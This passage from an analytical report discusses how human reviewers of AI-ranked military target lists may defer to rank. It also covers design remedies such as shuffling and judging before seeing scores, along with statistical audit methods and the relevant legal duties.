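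Later work has changed what these methods measure. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) uses exposure to evaluate ranking systems and requires similar exposure for items of similar relevance, partly to prevent feedback loops. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that sharing exposure by merit can still leave some items much worse off than if they had another item's positions. It proposes comparing items' impact, such as clicks, instead of their exposure. *What's in a Query* (2025) balances attention over a series of different searches when upcoming searches are not known in advance.

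Much of this research treats exposure as something that items deserve. That makes sense for hotel owners and job applicants, who want people to look at them, but not for targets. An army could still use stochastic ranking to stop tiny differences in score from causing large differences in scrutiny. Biega and colleagues' running count would be harder to use because it needs items that appear in many rankings, and a nomination may appear in only one.

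### Hiding the rank and score

Readers of a shuffled list can still see how the machine rated each entry if scores appear beside the entries. But hiding the scores while keeping the ranked order may achieve little, since position mattered and the score didn't in Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint experiment.

Gibb and Riemen write that the Dutch police's idea of removing scores and shuffling candidate lists needs more research. The police already require examiners to finish analyzing a crime-scene print before they see a candidate's print, so that a clear print doesn't lead them to imagine features in a smeared one. If an examiner reports a match, two others examine it without access to each other's work.

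Stewart and Kukucka propose two procedures for facial recognition. The more cautious one hides the scores and randomizes the order of the faces. The other hides the scores until the user has recorded a decision, then reveals them and documents any change to the decision. They accept that the second procedure may not prevent bias, but it would show when someone's judgment had moved toward the machine's output.

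Experiments outside forensic science give some support to having people make their own judgment before they see a machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge the guilt of defendants from witness testimony, with advice from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment. The researchers modeled the task on RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. Agudo and colleagues suspect that officials comply partly because they see the software's assessment first and only confirm or change it.

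In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested good advice as well as bad. Trainee teachers in China chose a response to each of 12 classroom situations and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the odds were 0.82 times as high for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance.

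If that loss is real, judging first isn't always worthwhile. Suppose trainees who see the advice first are right 40 percent of the time when it is misleading and 70 percent when it is good. By Yan's estimates, judging first would change these figures to 56 and 66 percent, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one recommendation in five was misleading.

Having reviewers judge each target before they see the machine's score would also require opening the folders in an order other than priority, because priority order reveals much about the score even if the screen hides it.

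### What reviewers lose

If a rank reflects evidence that isn't in the folder, hiding the rank may lead to worse decisions. It is better to add that evidence to the folder, where the officer can judge it directly. Hiding a ranking of targets by value makes sense only while officers are checking validity, because the commander needs the ranking later to choose among lawful targets.

Random order is harder to use with urgent targets. Suppose a rocket launcher in the top band of the 60 nominations will move in an hour. If the army shuffled the list within bands, the officer would finish the launcher's folder too late half the time. If it shuffled the whole list, the officer would be too late five times out of six. The army could put urgent nominations in a separate queue, ordered by deadline, but the officer would then see a meaningful order in the cases where there is the least time to check.

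Shuffling could also cause reviewers to miss more of what they are looking for. In the 2010 test of fingerprint systems, the best one put the right print first in two-thirds of searches. Suppose that examiners miss 5 percent of matches in first place and 15 percent of those lower on a list of 15. They would miss about 8 percent overall in the machine's order. With the same habits and a shuffled list, they would miss about 14 percent, because most of the matches would be lower down.

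Their habits might change, however. Examiners who neglected the lower prints because they trusted the order would have no reason to do so on a list they knew was shuffled, but those who neglected them because they were tired would miss more matches than before. The fingerprint experiment doesn't show which would happen, because it tested the effect of position and not whether an openly shuffled list improves accuracy.

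Little direct evidence comes from experts. The Dutch safeguards come from daily casework, and Gibb and Riemen present them as good practice, not as the results of a controlled trial. OSAC's *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), from a US program for forensic standards, calls for more research on how case information affects fingerprint examiners. That research could support rules for revealing the information in stages. Expert panels supply the scores for funding lotteries, but they do so before the draw. Yan tested trainees, Agudo and colleagues' first experiment used members of the public, and Biega and colleagues modeled people's attention with formulas. No published study has tested any of these methods on target review.

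## Testing approval records for dependence on rank

An army could check its approval records to find out whether its reviewers favor targets at the top of the list. It would need more detailed records than a log of approvals, and a way to separate the effect of rank from the effects of merit and time.

### What each record should hold

The army needs a record for every nomination on the list, including those that reviewers rejected or never opened.

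| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Rank, display position and score, as the reviewer saw them | Sorting or filtering may have changed the machine's order |
| Everything else on the screen, such as colors or warnings | A red marker could have an effect that looks like an effect of rank |
| Time opened | Position and time of day can have separate effects |
| Time spent | A 20-second look is different from a full review |
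| Evidence consulted | A reviewer can open a folder without reading what is in it |
| Decision, including rejections and delays | Approvals alone don't give an approval rate |
| Reviewer, by code number | Some reviewers are stricter than others |
| Queue length | Twentieth of 25 is a different place from twentieth of 600 |
| Earlier appearances in the queue | Reviewers may treat a familiar nomination differently |
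| Software version and a copy of the folder | The auditor may want to rerun the ranking or repeat the review |

The copy of the folder matters because intelligence changes. The IDF writes that it regularly updates the Lavender database. An auditor who looked up an entry in June might find evidence that the reviewer didn't have in March, and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had ignored it.

Review time is hard to measure because a folder left open over lunch can be mistaken for a careful review. A timer that stops when the reviewer is inactive would help, but it would miss time spent thinking.

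### Why approval rates by rank aren't enough

A plot of approval rate against rank cannot by itself distinguish reviewers' bias toward the top of the list from a good ranking, because either can make the approval rate fall with rank.

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, encountered this problem at Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off work shifts. The app shows each worker 16 recommended job listings, which the worker can mark as favorites. Workers were about ten percentage points less likely to favorite the listing in 16th place than the one in first. But Timee's standard software ranks listings by how likely the worker is to favorite them, so the first should do better even if position has no effect. Sekiya and colleagues therefore call the pattern consistent with position bias but not evidence that position caused the drop.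 Their sample of more than 800,000 listing views made the estimate precise but did not separate the two explanations.

Adjusting for the machine's score doesn't solve the problem either. Within one list, the score determines the rank, so two nominations with the same score can have very different ranks only if they come from different lists. A score of 70, for example, might rank fifth on a quiet day and 40th on a busy one. But reviewers have less time for each folder on busy days, so the comparison mixes the effect of rank with the effect of haste.

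The effect of time within the shift can also be mistaken for an effect of rank. At six minutes per nomination, a reviewer who starts at the top opens the first folder at the beginning of an eight-hour shift and the 80th just before it ends. By then the reviewer may be tired, hurried or worried about a quota, any of which could change the approval rate even if the reviewer pays no attention to rank. Recording the time doesn't separate the two effects if everyone starts at the top and works at the same pace, because rank and time then increase together.

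The army could instead have half its reviewers start at the bottom. Suppose that these are the approval rates for nominations of equal merit:

| | Opened early in the shift | Opened late in the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | 80% | 72% |
| Bottom of the list | 76% | 68% |

Reviewers who start at the top approve 80 percent there and 68 percent at the bottom, a gap of 12 points. Those who start at the bottom approve 72 percent at the top and 76 percent at the bottom, a gap of −4 points. Averaging the gaps cancels out the effect of time, and halving the difference between them cancels out the effect of position:

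Effect of position: (12 − 4) / 2 = 4 points

Effect of time: (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points

An auditor who saw only the first group would have attributed all 12 points to rank. The calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. If tired reviewers rely more on rank, the effect of rank will change during the shift.

Nominations left over from earlier days may add another difference. Timee's workers were less likely to favorite a listing if they had seen it on previous days. Reviewers might likewise be less interested in a nomination that has been near the bottom of their screens all week.

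### Random swaps

Software can break the link between position and merit by randomly swapping neighboring nominations before anyone sees the list. Any advantage reviewers then give the upper nomination must come from its position, as in the search experiments.

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes an early test of this on a search engine for scientific papers. The researchers recorded 44,399 searches over about three months by people who didn't know about the experiment. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a version that changed the rankings even less, swapping only one neighboring pair in each affected search on Thumbtack, a site for hiring professionals.

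Thumbtack's researchers decided against shuffling the whole list because they expected it to give customers visibly worse results, and they worried that customers who noticed the strange order would stop trusting it. The experiment would then have measured how people treat a random list rather than the normal one. If an auditor shuffled a whole target queue, reviewers could also stop trusting the order, and the audit could find little bias in a headquarters where approvals normally depend heavily on rank.

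Swaps work only if they change nothing except position. If the screen still shows the scores, a reviewer who sees an 81 above an 84 will know that something is wrong. The main weakness is that each swap moves a nomination only one place. If approval falls by five percentage points over 50 places, the average drop per place is a tenth of a point, which is almost impossible to detect. Swapping the first nomination with the 20th would produce a larger effect but would also disrupt the queue more.

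### Page breaks and cutoffs

Suppose a screen shows 20 nominations at a time. The 20th and 21st may be almost equal in merit, but reviewers have to scroll or turn the page to see the 21st. An auditor can compare nominations just above and below the break without changing the order. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

The auditor fits one line to the approval rates above the break and another to those below it. Both lines may slope downward because merit declines, but merit has no reason to drop suddenly between the 20th and 21st places. If the upper line reaches 78 percent at the break and the lower one starts at 72 percent, the estimated effect of the break is six points. As an equation:

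approval = α + ξ × A + γ₁ × z + γ₂ × z × A

Here z is the distance from the break, and A is 1 above the break and 0 below it. The γ terms describe the two slopes, and ξ is the jump. In the example, α is 72 and ξ is 6. *Performative Power* (2022) gives a similar equation for the best-known use of this method on a ranked list.

*Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015) compared neighboring Google ads that had nearly the same score. Google placed ads by a score that combined the advertiser's bid with a quality score, so when two neighboring ads were nearly tied, which one came first was close to chance. Researchers usually can't make this comparison because competitors keep their bids secret, but Narayanan and Kalyanam had data from four retailers that had once been rivals and now belonged to the same company.

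According to Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, the estimated effects of ad position were much smaller than a simple comparison of click rates would suggest, sometimes only a third or a quarter as large, and some positions had no effect. The top ads got about 20 percent more clicks than the ones directly beneath them, but moving from third place to second did not increase clicks. Farther down the right side of the page, where users had to scroll to see the ads, moving from sixth place to fifth raised clicks by 16.7 percent. An auditor who assumed that every step down a list matters equally would miss a pattern like this.

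The method assumes that nominations on either side of the break are alike. Peng and Ning (2019), in *Regression Discontinuity Design under Self-selection*, explain how this assumption can fail. If students know the test score they need for a scholarship, some will study harder to reach it, so the students just above the line may differ from those just below it. Similarly, a unit that knows the software sends only nominations above 60 points for review might add details to a folder until it scores 61.

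Peng and Ning show that the measured jump then combines the real effect of the cutoff with the effect of the difference between the groups. If experienced analysts prepared 60 percent of the nominations just above the break and 40 percent of those just below it, and reviewers approve experienced analysts' nominations 15 points more often, the difference in who prepared them accounts for 0.2 × 15 = 3 points of the six-point jump. An auditor can detect such differences by plotting the nominations' other traits against score and looking for jumps at the break. Moving the cutoff may not help because, according to *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026), scores can change in response to where the cutoff is.

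Even a valid estimate applies only near the break, so a jump between the 20th and 21st places is weak evidence about whether reviewers give the first nomination too much credit.

### Two rankers that disagree

Armies update their software, and a new version may put the same nomination in a different place. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) use such differences to measure the effect of position without running a new experiment. Suppose the old version would put a group of nominations in fifth place and the new one would put them in 15th. If chance decides which version handles each nomination, those shown in fifth place and those shown in 15th have equal merit on average. An approval rate of 70 percent in fifth place and 64 percent in 15th would then show a position effect of six percentage points.

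The auditor only needs to calculate where the other software version would have ranked a nomination, so no reviewer has to judge it twice. The records should include the software version so that the auditor can do this.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against random swaps on two working search engines. On the search engine for scientific papers, three rankers put only about 7 percent of documents in the same place, so the method could use nearly every document. Its estimates mostly fell within the margin of error of the swap experiment and were more precise. On Google Drive, two rankers gave the same top five results for about 75 percent of searches, but with 877,689 searches the method still came close to the swap results. Raw click rates were the least accurate of the methods they compared.

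The comparison is valid only if both versions handle the same mix of cases. A randomized test ensures this, apart from chance differences. If one version replaces the other, the mix must stay the same over time, which *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) also assumes. In a war, the mix will probably change. An army may strike the most obvious targets in the first week, so a version installed in the second week would handle harder cases and seem to lower approvals.

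Giving the new version to one headquarters and keeping the old one at another isn't much better. Sekiya and colleagues tested Timee's new recommendation software in one Japanese prefecture and compared the results with a neighboring prefecture. They caution that their estimates describe only that rollout, because an experiment with two regions can't support broad statistical conclusions, however many workers it includes.

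Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022) took a related approach at LinkedIn in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*. They chose a past experiment that had changed how advertisers set their bids, because it moved ads without changing the software's estimate of how relevant they were to users. The effect of position is the change in clicks divided by the change in position. Similarly, if a software update moved some nominations up four places on average and raised their approval rate by two percentage points, the effect would be half a percentage point per place.

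This test fails if the update affected approvals in any other way, for example by adding a new satellite image to the folder. It also provides no evidence about items that the update didn't move. LinkedIn's bidding experiment, for example, had no significant effect on the position of 43 percent of the ad campaigns.

### Blind re-review

An auditor can also ask new reviewers to judge the same nominations in random order, without seeing the ranks, the scores or the original decisions. Suppose the results are:

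Original review: 85 percent approved at the top, 55 percent at the bottom

Blind review: 75 percent approved at the top, 65 percent at the bottom

Merit seems to explain ten points of the original 30-point gap. The other 20 came from something about the original review, which could be rank or the time of day. To tell these apart, the auditor would still need to vary where in the list reviewers start.

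The comparison assumes that the blind reviewers have the same evidence and apply the same standards at both ends of the list. It can fail if they know that the army has already struck the target, or if they guess the rank from the folder, since a national headquarters is obviously near the top of any list ranked by value. Agreement between the two reviews doesn't prove that either is right, because reviewers who rely on the same outdated database will repeat its mistakes whether or not they can see the rank.

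The auditor also has to choose nominations by rank rather than by the original decision. Blind reviewers who saw only approved nominations would reject some of them even if rank had no influence, because reviewers often disagree about borderline cases. The sample would contain no originally rejected nominations that reviewers might approve, so nothing would offset these reversals.

### Test items with known answers

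The most direct way to measure mistakes is to plant nominations whose correct answer the auditor already knows. For example, the software could take an old nomination that turned out to be a school and insert it at a random place in the list. If reviewers approve such nominations more often near the top, the position in the list is causing errors.

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* used a rough version of this idea. It had no expert judgments of its search results, so it assumed that the 50th result was usually worse than the first few and randomly swapped it with one of the top eight.

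Test items have to look like real ones. If reviewers recognize them, perhaps because the images are old, they will take special care and the measured error rate will be too low. Invented cases may also be easier than real ones, because whoever writes them knows what is wrong and may make the error too obvious. The software must prevent any approved test item from reaching a pilot.

### How many decisions an audit needs

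Reviewers' decisions vary for many reasons, so a small audit can miss a real effect. The usual formula for comparing two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For approval rates of 80 and 75 percent:

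7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Approval rates | Decisions per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% and 79.9% | 2.5 million |

The last row covers swaps of neighbors when a five-point effect builds up evenly over 50 places. Even a large army would struggle to collect the number of decisions this test would need.

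A headquarters that reviews 240 nominations a day could collect the 2,180 decisions needed to detect a five-point difference in about nine days. Comparing only the top and bottom tenths of each day's reviews would take about 45 days. An auditor needs about 200 test items in each group to distinguish a 10 percent error rate from a 20 percent one. If one nomination in 50 is a test item, collecting them would take nearly three months.

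The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. If each reviewer works with only one version of the list, a few strict reviewers in one group can distort the result. With 100 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of just 0.02 between decisions by the same person, the audit needs about three times as many decisions. Showing every reviewer both versions is more efficient.

### How error rates can mislead

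Even if an army finds out which approvals were wrong, comparing error rates by rank can mislead it about which end of the list has more position bias.

In this example, the top and bottom of the list each contain 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are valid at the top and 600 at the bottom. Reviewers approve 95 percent of valid nominations regardless of rank.

| Invalid nominations that reviewers approve | Wrong approvals (top, bottom) | Share of approvals that are wrong (top, bottom) |
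|---|---|---|
| 20 percent at both ends | 20, 80 | 2.3%, 12.3% |
| 60 percent at the top, 20 percent at the bottom | 60, 80 | 6.6%, 12.3% |

In the first row, reviewers are equally careful at both ends of the list, but approvals at the bottom are five times as likely to be wrong because more of the nominations there are invalid. In the second row, reviewers are three times as likely to approve an invalid nomination if it is at the top. Approvals at the top are still less likely to be wrong, so an auditor might tell reviewers to take more care at the bottom.

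A better measure is the share of invalid nominations that reviewers approved, but calculating it requires knowing which of the rejected nominations were also invalid. This measure can still mislead, because an invalid nomination may have ranked near the top due to unusually deceptive evidence, which would also deceive a reviewer who never saw the rank. Placing test items at random ranks avoids this problem, because equally deceptive items then appear at both ends of the list.

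### Obstacles in military use

Outside researchers can't see armies' approval records, and armies have some good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who learned that reviewers rarely reached the bottom of the list could try to make its forces look unimportant. Auditors with security clearance could test the records and publish only totals, though outsiders would then have to trust the auditors.

Many armies may not have the records this test needs. The IDF's account of its approval process doesn't mention a record of the suggestions that analysts drop. Suppose that analysts reject 70 of 100 suggestions and the commander approves 29 of the remaining 30. A log of the commander's decisions would show an approval rate of 97 percent, which would look like rubber-stamping, although only 29 percent of the suggestions passed both reviews.

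In the 2025 SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun point out that armies can use AI decision support systems at many stages of targeting. That can make it hard to trace how a decision to use force was made. An audit of the final approval would miss a bias that entered several steps earlier.

Armies also often can't establish the truth about the targets they struck or rejected. If an army checks a strike against the same intelligence that led to the nomination, agreement is very weak evidence that the nomination was right.

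Randomizing live decisions also raises an ethical problem. If reviewers favor the top of the list and a random swap moves a weak nomination up, people could die because of an experiment they never agreed to join. Experimenting on real strikes isn't justified if a safer test would answer the question, even though swapping nominations with nearly equal scores arguably adds no danger on average, since their order is already close to arbitrary.

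Exercises and replayed cases avoid the danger because no strike follows. Officers could review closed cases in different orders, with the folders as they were at the time. At six minutes per case, 28 officers could make 2,240 decisions in one eight-hour shift, enough to detect a five-point difference if the decisions were close to independent. But the officers might behave differently in a war. Blind re-review can also take place during real operations. If a strike needs both approvals, a second review can stop or delay it but can't cause it.

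### Duties in law and policy

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is unclear how far this requirement covers decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it should cover systems that influence how armies use weapons. But a legal review of new software doesn't provide a continuing check on the people who use it.

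Blanchard and Bruun write that audit trails and procedures for investigating harmful incidents, which states have discussed for autonomous weapons, are also relevant to decision-support systems. As of June 2025, no international forum was devoted to regulating these systems.

The American rules on reporting unanswered vetting requests and unattacked targets cover parts of the record, but neither requires staff to save what a reviewer saw on the screen. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but exempts those exclusively for military use.
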